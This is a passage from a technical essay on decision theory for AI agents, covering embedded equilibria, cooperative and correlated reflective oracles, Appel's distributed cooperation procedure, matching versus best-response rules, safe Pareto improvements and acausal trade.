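An embedded equilibrium removes some of this freedom. All players use one commonly known dependency distribution, which describes how their policies are related. They may be related because the players are kin, for instance, or because a designer runs the same program in both places. A player uses the true probabilities for actions it sometimes takes and the dependency distribution for actions it never takes. The idea draws heavily on the "dependency equilibria" that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2003.

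Let a be the probability under this distribution that the other player cooperates given that a player cooperates, and b the probability that the other cooperates given that the player defects. When both players cooperate, each gets 1 and would expect 2b from defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at most 1/2. When both defect, each gets 0 and would expect 2a − 1 from cooperating, so mutual defection is an equilibrium if a is at most 1/2.

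| Dependency distribution | a | b | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copies | 1 | 0 | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |
| unrelated, usually defect | 0.3 | 0.3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| unrelated, usually cooperate | 0.9 | 0.9 | not an equilibrium | not an equilibrium |

The first row is the intended result. The second looks like a flaw in the definition, since it supports cooperation between players with no similarity. In the second case, a player cooperates because defecting would surprise it so much that it would stop believing the other player cooperates and go back to the dependency distribution.

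The cooperative equilibrium between copies is also fragile. Suppose that each copy defects by accident one time in a hundred, independently of the other. Defecting now has a positive probability, so the true probabilities apply, and the other copy cooperates 99 per cent of the time whether or not this one defects. Δ is therefore 0, and cooperating is no longer a best response. The objection about self-knowledge applies here too, because when both copies know their own odds, the result of one copy's private coin flip is no evidence about what the other will do.

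### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium (Theorem 4.12). The theorem assumes that each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every move, plays an embedded best response, and has beliefs that contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Then, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, each agent's beliefs are within ε of the actual distribution of future play. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium (Theorem 4.24).

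Neither theorem determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Both hold for the copies that learn to cooperate and for the copies that defect forever. If the agents' beliefs treat the players' policies as independent, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer had already proved.

The guarantee is weaker for agents that don't know the payoffs or can't see everything. They approach a subjective *correlated* embedded equilibrium, in which each player's private history acts as a signal correlated with the other players' signals. This rules out very little, because for any deterministic policies in any environment, there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium (Proposition 4.29). As with the dogmatic priors described earlier, this happens because agents never test their beliefs about actions they avoid.

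In this setting a causal agent can also cooperate. Suppose it doesn't know how its opponent works, and it assigns probability α to the hypothesis that its environment contains a device that copies its move. It then cooperates under the same condition on α as the embedded agent. The hypothesis is false, since the opponent is a separate player that moves at the same time, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

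### The reflective universal inductor

The theorems assume a grain of truth, so the agents need a class of universes that includes universes containing agents like themselves. A reflective oracle provides such a class, by much the same method as for agents that don't predict themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

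A reflective oracle answers questions about any single machine, while the oracle behind the inductor answers questions about one overall prediction, the weighted average of all the universes in the class. Each question is whether, after a given history, the average gives a possible next bit a probability above a given threshold. The oracle answers by the same rule as a reflective oracle. The average includes universes whose inhabitants use this same oracle to predict, so the oracle, like a reflective oracle, can exist only if there is a fixed point. The framework includes a proof that there is one for every suitable prior but leaves open whether there might be several.

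| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | any one machine | the average over all universes |
| Machines that never finish | the oracle fills in the missing probability | the missing probability doesn't count |
| Priors | agents can have different ones | all agents share one |
| Queries per output | no limit | a limit that the program sets before it starts asking |
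| Planning | exact, over an infinite horizon | approximate, over a finite horizon that can grow |

The inductor is closer to a learned prediction model, which also gives its user one overall prediction rather than a separate assessment of each possible program. Its drawbacks are the shared prior and the restricted planning. For some environments and reference machines, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never approaches a best response to its own beliefs. The agents do converge if the planning horizon grows without limit and the approximation errors shrink to 0.

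With either device, the agents converge to the correlated kind of equilibrium that almost any behaviour can satisfy. The devices make the evidential agents' beliefs consistent with each other, but whether the agents cooperate still depends on their priors.

### Trained agents that infer whom they are playing

Some of the same researchers later ran experiments with learning agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they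 had to infer it from the moves.

The team used two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats other players as part of the environment. In the other, inspired by the embedded framework, a network learns to predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards, simulates how the game would continue after each action, and shifts towards the actions with better predicted results.

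Across ten random seeds, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other under both methods. They ended up defecting against each other if they trained only against another learner, or if they received information identifying their opponent at the start of the game.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. Training against random strategies taught a network to identify its opponent during the game and adapt to it. The team froze such a network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to exploit the frozen one's adaptation, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

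Extortion needs later rounds in which the victim can adapt, and a one-shot dilemma has none. Extortion would also fail over 100 rounds between perfect best responders who knew when the game would end, because they would defect in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The researchers chose 100 rounds because networks this small behave in such a game much as they would in an endless one.

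The experiment also gives little sign that the networks cooperated because they took their own moves as evidence. The standard learning method also produced cooperation, although it involves no model of the other player. Learners that were told they faced another learner defected, whereas in the twins' dilemma recognising a similar opponent is the reason to cooperate. These results don't refute the evidential argument, because the learners adjusted their networks separately and so were not exact copies. A direct test would need a single round between agents that know how similar they are, with no future payoffs at stake.

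## First dispute: who or what selects the shared prediction

A cooperative oracle selects one good prediction for all the agents that use it. If two agents have no shared oracle and each chooses a prediction alone, they may choose good predictions that don't match.

In an online discussion, one critic wrote that the oracle would need a "will of its own" to get beyond mutual defection, and came to see it as another solution that somebody imposes on the players from above. Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction* gives the oracle a smaller role, using Pareto optimality only to choose between accurate predictions. But when several predictions are accurate, the separated agents lack exactly this way of choosing between them.

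### The film and the board game

Appel's example of the film and the board game shows what can go wrong. Call the player who prefers the film Ann and the one who prefers the board game Bob. In Appel's version, the film is also worth something to a person who goes alone, so these payoffs fit:

| Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | film | 3 | 2 |
| home | home | 2 | 3 |
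| film | home | 1 | 0 |
| home | film | 0 | 1 |

As before, each goes wherever the other is more likely to go, and a cooperative oracle may lead both to go to the film or both to stay home.

Suppose Ann and Bob consult different cooperative oracles. Ann's oracle predicts that both will go to the film, and Bob's predicts that both will stay at home. Ann goes out and gets 1, while Bob stays in and gets 0. Both predictions are false, but neither oracle breaks the definition of a reflective oracle, which only has to be right about programs that use it. So the players need to share an oracle even to predict each other correctly.

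They don't need to be certain they have one. Suppose Ann's oracle predicts the film, and she thinks Bob's does too with probability s. She expects a payoff of 1 + 2s from going to the film and 2 − 2s from staying in, so going is better if s is above 1/4. For Bob, in the same position, s must be above 1/2.

Abram Demski, in *Contra Common Knowledge* (2023), argues more generally that coordination doesn't require common knowledge. In his example, two generals can win only by attacking together, and one in a hundred of their messages gets lost. One general can write "I will attack at noon" and then do so, because the other will probably receive the message and has every reason to believe it. A message like this would also let Ann and Bob coordinate their evening. Without one, they need some other reason to think their oracles agree.

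### Ruling out outcomes cell by cell

In *Distributed Cooperation*, Appel replaces the oracle with a procedure that the players carry out themselves. A version for two players with two moves each had already circulated among Garrabrant's colleagues, and Appel extended it to any finite game.

The procedure first divides each player's set of mixed strategies into small pieces. For a player with two moves, the pieces are short segments of the line of probabilities from 0 to 1. For a player with three moves, the strategies form a triangle, and the pieces are smaller triangles within it. A cell combines one piece from each player, and its value to a player is that player's payoff at the cell's midpoint.

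Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff. If one cell is a Pareto improvement on another, every player must rank it higher, so a player with the same payoff in both cells ranks the one that is better for the other players higher.

As with fair sets, each player's rule for responding to predictions must be a Kakutani map. A player rules out a cell if its rule rejects its own part of every outcome in that cell, so no consistent prediction can lie there. The players then go through a series of rounds:

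1. A random number generator divides the cells that are already out among the players.
2. Each player adopts a rule that excludes the cells it has received. It may also exclude new cells, but only from the bottom of its ranking of those that remain.
3. If a player can't find such a rule, or nobody can exclude a new cell, the generator divides the cells again.
4. The procedure ends when one cell is left.

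The last cell is Pareto optimal among the cells. If another cell were a Pareto improvement on it, every player would rank that other cell higher, so whoever excluded it would have had to exclude the last cell first.

For Ann and Bob, the smallest useful grid splits each player's probability of going to the film at 1/2. Each player then has two intervals, with midpoints 1/4 and 3/4, so the grid has four cells.

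| Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff at the midpoint | Bob's payoff at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly film | mostly film | 2 | 1.5 |
| mostly home | mostly home | 1.5 | 2 |
| mostly film | mostly home | 1.5 | 1 |
| mostly home | mostly film | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first round, Ann can exclude her worst cell, in which she is mostly at home and Bob is mostly at the film, by going mostly to the film whenever Bob does. Her next worst is the cell in which she is mostly at the film and Bob is mostly at home. It ties with the cell in which both are mostly at home, but ranks lower because Bob prefers the latter. She can't exclude this cell too, because when Bob's probability is exactly 1/2, the two cells together contain all her strategies, and her rule must accept at least one strategy. By the same reasoning, Bob can exclude only the cell in which Ann is mostly at the film and he is mostly at home.

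That leaves the two cells in which Ann and Bob are mostly together. In the second round, the generator might give each player the cell that player just excluded. Ann can then exclude hers by going mostly to the film whatever Bob does, which also excludes the cell in which both stay at home. Bob has to follow her to the film to exclude his, so he can't exclude the cell in which both go there, and they end up at the film.

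If the generator swaps the two excluded cells, Bob can stay mostly at home whatever Ann does. Ann then has to follow him, and they play the board game. If one player receives both cells, that player can't exclude both, and the generator runs again. How Ann and Bob spend the evening therefore depends on the random numbers.

### Why the procedure never gets stuck

Appel's proof has to show that whenever at least two cells remain, some division of the excluded cells lets a player exclude another cell. Appel puts the players in a fixed order and chooses one remaining cell as a backup.

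The last player takes every excluded cell where its piece differs from its piece in the backup. The second-to-last player then takes every remaining excluded cell where its piece differs from its piece in the backup, and so on. Every excluded cell differs from the backup in at least one player's piece, so some player takes it.

Each player can exclude its share with a continuous rule. In or near a cell in its share, the player shifts its strategy towards the middle of its piece in the backup. Elsewhere it plays whatever the oracle, or any other predictor, predicts. The shift makes every outcome in its share inconsistent, but every other cell still contains outcomes that the player accepts.

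We still need to find a player who can exclude another cell. We start with the last player's lowest-ranked remaining cell. If another remaining cell has a different piece for that player, we use that cell as the backup, and the last player can exclude its lowest-ranked cell by the same method. If all the remaining cells have the same piece for the last player, we try the player before it. We will find a suitable player because different cells must differ in at least one player's piece.

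If Bob is the last player, for example, his lowest-ranked remaining cell is the one in which both mostly go to the film. He excludes that cell, and the cell in which both mostly stay at home serves as the backup. If Ann were last, she would exclude the board game. The proof works with either order.

### An improvement that the midpoints hide

A commenter on *Distributed Cooperation* found that a cell may be Pareto optimal among the cells but far from Pareto optimal in the game. Suppose three players end up in a cell whose midpoint gives them (2, 2, 3), and another cell's midpoint gives (100, 100, 2.9999999). The second is not a Pareto improvement, because the third player loses a ten-millionth of a unit. But the game may contain an outcome very near the second midpoint that gives (100, 100, 3), which is much better than the first midpoint for two players and no worse for the third. Using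 smaller cells doesn't guarantee that this problem goes away.

Appel accepted the objection and proposed a weaker guarantee. If the cells are small enough, the procedure should end at or very near an outcome from which no change improves *everyone's* payoff by more than a chosen amount δ. He said he would work on a proof.

This guarantee holds even if the payoffs contain small errors. It also lets the players rank cells by their own payoffs alone, without the special condition about Pareto improvements, which the commenter had thought unlikely to follow from any general theory of decisions. But the first two players may still get 2 each instead of 100, the result that prompted the objection, because moving from (2, 2, 3) to (100, 100, 3) doesn't help the third player.

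### What the players still have to share

The procedure requires a common source of random numbers. If Ann and Bob each ran it with their own generator, Ann might finish with the film and Bob with the board game. In this game, how the excluded cells are assigned to the players determines who gets their way. This counts against Appel's view that excluding somebody else's cells isn't really an imposition because nobody could have played them.

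The players must also be able to see one another's rules. Appel assumes that everyone can simulate everyone else's strategy and so knows which cells are ruled out. This assumption suits programs that have each other's source code, but the programs must also use the same grid and follow the same procedure.

In some games the random numbers don't matter. In HiLo, the two players' payoffs are always equal, so the cell nearest to both choosing high is the only Pareto optimal one, and every run ends there. The prisoner's dilemma has many Pareto optimal outcomes, but on a grid of four cells the procedure still has only one result if both players exclude what they can in each round. In the first round, each player excludes the cell in which it mostly cooperates and the other mostly defects. Mutual defection is then the worst remaining cell for both, and the only division of the excluded cells that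 allows further progress leads to mutual cooperation. Two agents could therefore run the procedure separately on this grid and reach the same answer.

### Shared random signals

Ann and Bob could also share the benefits of the evening equally by flipping a coin that both can see. If they go to the film on heads and stay at home on tails, each gets 2.5 on average. If they randomise independently instead, their payoffs are equal only when Ann goes to the film with probability 1/2, and each then gets only 1.5, whatever Bob does.

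The loss can also be large in a prisoner's dilemma with a greater temptation to defect. If a lone defector gets 10 instead of 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a shared coin that chooses who defects gives each player 4.5 on average. Players who randomise independently and get equal payoffs can each get at most about 2.53.

Armstrong proposed GP, for "globally Pareto", to reach outcomes like these, which LP and neLP can't. GP uses a random signal that both players see before they move. It asks the oracle how its own move, the other player's move and the signal will vary together. If the predicted outcome is not Pareto optimal, GP chooses a better target and a small random set of signal values. It plays its part of the target when one of those values comes up, and otherwise does what the oracle predicted. For a target that is half film and half board game, it would divide those values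 equally between the two.

GP's change makes the prediction false, so Armstrong concluded that only Pareto optimal outcomes can be consistent. As with LP, this doesn't determine which optimal outcome the players reach. GP also needs an extra test to avoid exploitation.

Cooper and colleagues found a similar benefit for programs that simulate each other. With a shared random sequence, these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than it could guarantee itself. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation-based programs can't reach all of these payoffs without shared randomness. The good outcomes that shared randomness adds also leave the players with more outcomes to choose between.

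Agents that can't communicate might take their signal from something they both already know, such as the digits of π. They would still have to start at the same digit and interpret it the same way.

### Reflective oracles with correlated answers

An ordinary reflective oracle randomises separately for each call, so it can't give the players a shared random outcome. Jessica Taylor's *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles* proposes a version that can. A single random draw selects a whole oracle, with one definite answer for each machine, and all the players consult it. The answers that different players receive can therefore be correlated.

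Taylor calls a distribution over oracles reflective if every answer that can occur is correct given that it has occurred. Suppose half the oracles answer "film" to both Ann and Bob, and the other half answer "home" to both. Ann asks which move has the highest expected payoff for her. When she receives "film", Bob has received "film" too, so she gets 3 by going and 0 by staying, and the answer is correct. The same check works for Bob and for "home".

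Taylor proves that such distributions exist for any finite set of provably halting machines if no machine's query depends on the probabilities of its own answers, a condition that excludes the liar. For players who choose best responses, the reflective distributions correspond exactly to the correlated equilibria of their game, just as ordinary reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria.

Any mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective. For example, if one always sends Ann and Bob to the film and another always keeps them at home, a half-and-half mixture of the two is reflective. Nash equilibria don't generally have this property. A follow-up, *Finding Reflective Oracle Distributions Using a Kakutani Map*, shows that the set of reflective distributions is a Kakutani map of the payoffs or the players' policies. This might let players work out how changing their own policy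 would affect the equilibrium they reach. Approximate correlated equilibria are fairly quick to compute, and Taylor conjectures that approximate reflective distributions are too.

Correlation can often improve on independent play. Kirill Rudov reports in *Extreme Equilibria* that if three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium is generically better. But correlation doesn't help best responders in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever answer they have received, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

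Taylor's construction also needs a selector, because someone has to choose the weights and draw one oracle for everybody. If Ann and Bob each drew an oracle separately from the half-and-half distribution, they would spend half their evenings apart.

### Letting repeated play decide

Players who meet many times can reach a joint choice by trial and error. *Pavlov Generalizes* (2019) describes a learning rule by Marden, Young and Pao in which each player looks only at its own payoffs. A content player usually repeats its last move but occasionally experiments, and it tends to become discontented if its payoff changes. A discontented player moves at random until it becomes content again, which is more likely after a high payoff.

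If experiments are rare enough, the players eventually spend most of their time on moves that maximise the sum of their payoffs. The film and the board game both give Ann and Bob a total of 5, so either could become their usual choice. But convergence is very slow, because all the players have to become content at the same time. Players who become content more easily converge faster but accept a worse deal from a stubborn opponent.

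*Infra-Bayesian Haggling* proposes a different method, partly because the reflective-oracle approach requires all agents to choose the same one of an enormous number of fixed points. Each agent starts with an ambitious hypothesis about what the others will let it have, and tries another when the others' moves contradict it. Two friends who prefer different pubs would lower their demands until they were compatible, perhaps by going to each pub some of the time. If one friend always goes to the same pub, the other gives in. The essay gives informal arguments and conjectures for infinitely repeated games, but no proof yet that the agents reach a good outcome.

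In a comment on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising Decision Theory Is Hard* (2019), Demski called the distributed version of a cooperative oracle "not a real solution" because it ignores learning. But learning from past rounds can't replace the oracle for agents who meet only once, so they have to rely on whatever they had in common beforehand.

### What would settle the dispute

For some games, a symmetry argument shows that the payoffs alone can't select an outcome. Suppose the film is worth nothing to someone who goes alone, so Ann and Bob both get 0 when they are apart. If we swap Ann with Bob and the film with the board game, the game stays the same. A rule that ignores the names of the players and the moves has to treat the two good outcomes alike, so it can't choose between them. The best they can do with such a rule is to toss separate coins, which gives each of them 1.25, half of what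 they would get with a shared coin.

In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) studied this difficulty in agents that share a learning algorithm but not the labels for their actions and observations. They showed that other-play, an earlier algorithm for such agents, doesn't break ties consistently between equally good but incompatible solutions. A version with a tie-breaking rule is optimal. But zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem didn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination.

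People often break ties using labels. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) mentions the puzzle of where to look for a friend you have lost in New York, which people can solve because places in the city mean something to both of them. In Appel's original example, the film's value to someone who goes alone could break the tie in a similar way. If Ann and Bob both break ties in favour of the safer option, they both go to the film. If one of them uses alphabetical order instead, that player stays at home with the board game.

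Two copies of one program already share a tie-breaking rule, along with any random seed in their code, so they don't need an outside selector. Programs written separately are a harder case. In the discussion under Finnveden's essay, Demski thought it reasonable to ask for an algorithm that reaches Pareto optimal outcomes with others who use the same algorithm. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that this depends on what counts as the same algorithm, and on how much worse off the algorithm leaves its user in other situations.

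A theorem could answer Kosoy's first question for games with a single best consistent prediction. It would have to show that programs from some broad class still reach that prediction when each runs alone, even if they use different grids, tie-breaking rules and random numbers. If small differences between the programs led them to different predictions, the critics would be right that cooperative oracles assume the coordination they are supposed to explain.

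## Second dispute: whether it is rational to give up best response

Two matching agents with a cooperative oracle each get 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still think that both choose badly. The oracle predicts that the other player will certainly cooperate. Given that, defecting gives 2 and cooperating gives 1, so each agent could have gained 1 more by changing only its own move.

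### Why nobody collects the 2

The usual reply is that a different rule would have led to a different prediction. A matching agent's probability of cooperating, q, equals its opponent's, p, whatever rule the opponent follows. The opponent's payoff is then 2p − p = p, which is at most 1. The payoff of 2 in the objection requires p = 0 and q = 1, which an accurate oracle can't predict when the second player matches.

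Trying to gain a little more can greatly reduce an agent's payoff. If an opponent's rule is to cooperate slightly less often than the matching agent, both end up defecting, as we saw earlier, and the opponent gets 0 instead of 1. Defecting at a fixed rate reduces the payoff less, since a program that cooperates nine times out of ten whatever happens still gets 0.9.

The objector can accept all of this, because the reply compares rules and the objection was about a single act. Someone who writes a program for this game affects what the oracle will predict, so causal decision theory recommends writing a matching agent. By that theory, the finished agent still acts irrationally when it cooperates, so a rational programmer sometimes has to build an agent that makes irrational choices.

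Defenders of matching answer that the finished agent has no better choice available. An agent that would defect on seeing the prediction q = 1 is a different program, and an accurate oracle would not have predicted q = 1 for that program's matching opponent. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, uses the same reasoning. It selects the best output for a decision procedure, given that other agents' predictions also involve that procedure. Evidential decision theory gives matching agents only limited support, because an evidential agent that already knew the other's move would defect.

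The two sides give the same advice to anyone about to write a program. They disagree about what is rational for an agent that already exists and wasn't designed for this game.

### Choosing a rule before the game

Suppose each player chooses a rule before the game: best response, matching or unconditional cooperation. A cooperative oracle then selects the prediction. The table shows the first player's payoff.

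| First player's rule | Against best response | Against matching | Against unconditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| best response | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| matching | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| unconditional cooperation | −1 | 1 | 1 |

This larger game has two equilibria, one where both players match and one where both best-respond. If both match, a player who switches to best response drops from 1 to 0, and one who switches to unconditional cooperation still gets 1. If both best-respond, a player who switches to matching still gets 0, and one who switches to unconditional cooperation gets −1. In every other pair of rules, at least one player would gain by switching.

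The selection problem therefore recurs in the choice of rules. The matching pair of rules is better for both players, but the oracle can't select it because it takes their rules as given. The players would need another mechanism to select among rules, as a cooperative oracle selects among predictions.

The bad equilibrium is fragile, though. Let m be the probability that the other player matches and u the probability that it cooperates unconditionally. Matching earns m + u on average and best response earns 2u, so matching is better whenever m is greater than u, however likely the other player is to be a best responder. Matching does as well as best response against a best responder, and better against another matching agent.

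The good equilibrium is also vulnerable. Unconditional cooperators do as well as matching agents in a population that contains only these two, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. Once they make up more than half of the population, best response becomes the better rule.

Two matching agents are also in equilibrium only with the cooperative oracle. If an accurate oracle has both cooperate with probability 0.37, each gets a payoff of 0.37. Either could get 1 by cooperating unconditionally, because the other would match it.

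Adding more rules adds more equilibria. Oesterheld notes that Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz both proved folk theorems, which describe the payoffs that equilibria can produce, for games between programs. Some of these equilibria give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose one program always cooperates with a particular partner, which cooperates in return 60 per cent of the time, and both defect against every other program. The first player gets 0.2 on average and the second gets 1.4. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 0.

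### Two demands on a better rule

Matching gets only 1 against an unconditional cooperator, while best response gets 2. A better rule would exploit unconditional cooperators without giving other players a reason to exploit it. The fair set p ≤ q in *Cooperative Oracles* allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because how much the player cooperates depends on the oracle's arbitrary choice.

Against some opponents, the first player does best by cooperating with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability p + 0.1, capped at 1. While p is below 0.9, the first player's payoff is 2(p + 0.1) − p = p + 0.2, which rises with p. Above 0.9, the payoff is 2 − p, which falls as p rises. The best choice is therefore p = 0.9, for a payoff of 1.1. The table compares this opponent with two others.

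| Opponent | Payoff from p = 1 | Payoff from p = 0.9 | Payoff from p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| cooperates 10 points more often | 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| always cooperates | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |

In all three cases, an agent that cooperates fully sees the same prediction, that its opponent is certain to cooperate. To choose well, the agent has to know how the opponent would respond to less cooperation, which a prediction of the actual game doesn't show. The agent could ask the oracle how the opponent plays against another program, such as one that cooperates nine times in ten. But an opponent that reads code may treat that program differently from the agent, a weakness PrudentBot's test shares.

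The other demand is for a single rule that works in every game. Best response, which means taking the action with the highest expected payoff, is such a rule. Matching makes sense only if the players have corresponding moves and both do well by choosing alike. If both players match in Matching Pennies, they can both show heads every time. The second player then always loses, although it could win half the rounds by tossing a coin. A cooperative oracle doesn't help, because one player's gain is the other's loss and every prediction is Pareto optimal. In the ultimatum game, the proposer and the responder have no moves in common, so they can't match.

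The earlier examples avoid this by giving each game its own rule. Each driver in chicken matches the other's probability of swerving, up to 5/6, but someone had to solve the game to find that number. With these special rules, the designer has already done most of the work that a best-response agent does itself.

A general rule would need to identify a good outcome from the payoffs alone. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reviews methods from bargaining theory and concludes that the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a focal point, an outcome that separate agents converge on because it stands out. This solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the no-deal outcome, it selects full cooperation. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product,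 so the solution selects the same outcome. The same change did affect the result for players who refused to get less than each other.

The bargaining solution depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the players make no deal. One candidate is the Nash equilibrium. Another is the threat point, where each player chooses its no-deal action to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that bargaining from the threat point can lead to an outcome worse than a Nash equilibrium. Choosing a target outcome also does not fully specify a decision rule, because the agent must still decide how to respond to players who aim for a different one.

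### When both players hold out for more

Rules meant to protect a player's gains from exploitation can also destroy those gains. Suppose two players in the ultimatum game each insist on $90 of the $100. The proposer offers $10, the responder rejects anything below $90, and both get nothing. Either rule would have earned $90 against an opponent who gave in.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes how this could happen to agents that can make binding commitments. In its example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either finds out that the demands are incompatible.

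In response, the agenda proposes developing safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the agents could make the same demands as before but, if bargaining fails, simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a real war would destroy 40, and each side has an even chance of taking what remains. Each side's expected payoff is then 30 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one.

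Another example is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that opponents will threaten the new goal instead. Carrying out those threats then doesn't harm the original one. The successor should concede exactly as much as before.

Neither method requires the agents to agree on what is fair. But making conflict cheaper may tempt them to demand more, so an agent may refuse to take part unless it can rule this out. The agenda considers two conditions:

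- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other had refused to take part.
- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other would refuse.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. It might demand 60 per cent whether or not the other takes part, but only because it expected the other to take part when it set the demand. If it had known the other would not take part, it would have demanded 50 per cent. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether agents must also meet the second condition.

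Agents might also insist on different improvements, which the agenda calls the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results on renegotiation avoid this problem under certain conditions, but they assume that each agent can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. A matching agent lacks much the same information about an unconditional cooperator. The agenda also proposes reworking one of their algorithms, because its unconditional fallback outcome invites exploitation.

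Safe Pareto improvements are most useful when the players can't settle their disagreement about rules. They make a failed bargain less destructive, but they don't determine which bargain the players should aim for.

### Agents that can't check their predictions

So far, the players have had access to an oracle, to each other's source code, or to commitments they could verify. Agents in distant parts of the universe would have only their own models of one another. LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade* describes a more basic requirement, that each agent must infer some probability that a suitable partner exists.

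Stuart Armstrong examined this situation in *Acausal trade*, a 2017 essay series. He stresses that such agents know nothing about any particular partner. They may have a statistical picture of how the universe began and how often life evolves, and may have run some simulations, but an unusual agent cannot tell them it exists.

This weakens the reply to the deviation argument, because a different rule might not have led to a different prediction. Suppose the other player matches its prediction of the agent. With probability w the prediction reflects the agent's actual rule, and otherwise it reflects the average agent, which cooperates with probability c. Then

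q = wp + (1 − w)c

and the agent's payoff is

2q − p = (2w − 1)p + 2(1 − w)c

This rises with p only if w is above 1/2, the same threshold as for the evidential agents in the earlier section. An accurate oracle makes w equal to 1. If w is 0.1 and the average agent always cooperates, cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 1.8.

Armstrong's example is a group of humans who share one goal and will put one member in charge. By coincidence, they choose someone whose decision theory is unrelated to anyone else's. Distant agents don't know this, so that person can defect without affecting how they deal with humanity. The community can't plan to benefit from this, though, because the appointment would then no longer be unlikely. Similarly, an agent that finds an obvious argument for defecting should expect many others to find it too, so the average c would fall along with the agent's own p.

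Armstrong also noticed what he called a "double decrease", which Treutlein reproduces in some of his examples. Suppose each of two agents can raise the other's utility by x, which lowers its own by x²/2. If both certainly exist, each gives 1 and gains 1/2 overall. If each thinks the other exists only with probability r, each gives only r. Each then loses r²/2 and receives r with probability r, for an average gain of r²/2. Halving the probability therefore cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less. The effect is weaker if the returns to resources diminish faster, and Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic returns.

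The gain also depends on which bargain the agents have in mind. In another essay of *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines agents that negotiate before the universe begins, without knowing which of them will exist. Two agents equally likely to exist would each give the full 1, however small that likelihood was, with no double decrease. But an agent that exists and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its partner does would give up 0.5 for a return worth 0.1 on average. The deviation argument is much stronger here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where keeping to the rule left both players better off. Armstrong mostly sets such bargains aside. He adds that agents with different criteria of fairness will find it harder to reach a deal, and that any extra difficulty shrinks the trading network.

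### Compromise between distant agents

Treutlein writes about evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which similar agents in causally separate places cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. He thinks humans might be able to do this, but that trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

One of his examples shows what the agents have to agree on. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They are far apart, but each cares how the other spends their units. Alice's utility is the total that the two of them spend on her goals. Bob gets √(2x) from x units spent on his goals in one place, and his utility is the sum over both places. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets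 4.

Many other divisions would also leave both better off, with Alice getting anything between 10 and 12.5. The Nash bargaining solution gives her about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. The two also have to coordinate their contributions. If Alice spends 3 on Bob's goals and Bob spends 1, Alice still gets 11, but Bob gets only about 3.86 instead of 4. Treutlein proves that, in general, cooperators reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Alice and Bob would have to arrive at the same weights without any contact. They could get weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, for instance by giving them equal variance, but this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

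The number of agents also matters. In another example, each agent has one of two value systems with equal probability. It can cooperate, producing 2 for each value system, or defect, producing 3 for its own and 0 for the other. If everyone chooses alike and there is one other agent, an agent expects 4 from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting. With ten others, it expects 22 from cooperating and 18 from defecting. The agent loses 1 by cooperating itself, but gains an average of 0.5 from each other agent that cooperates.

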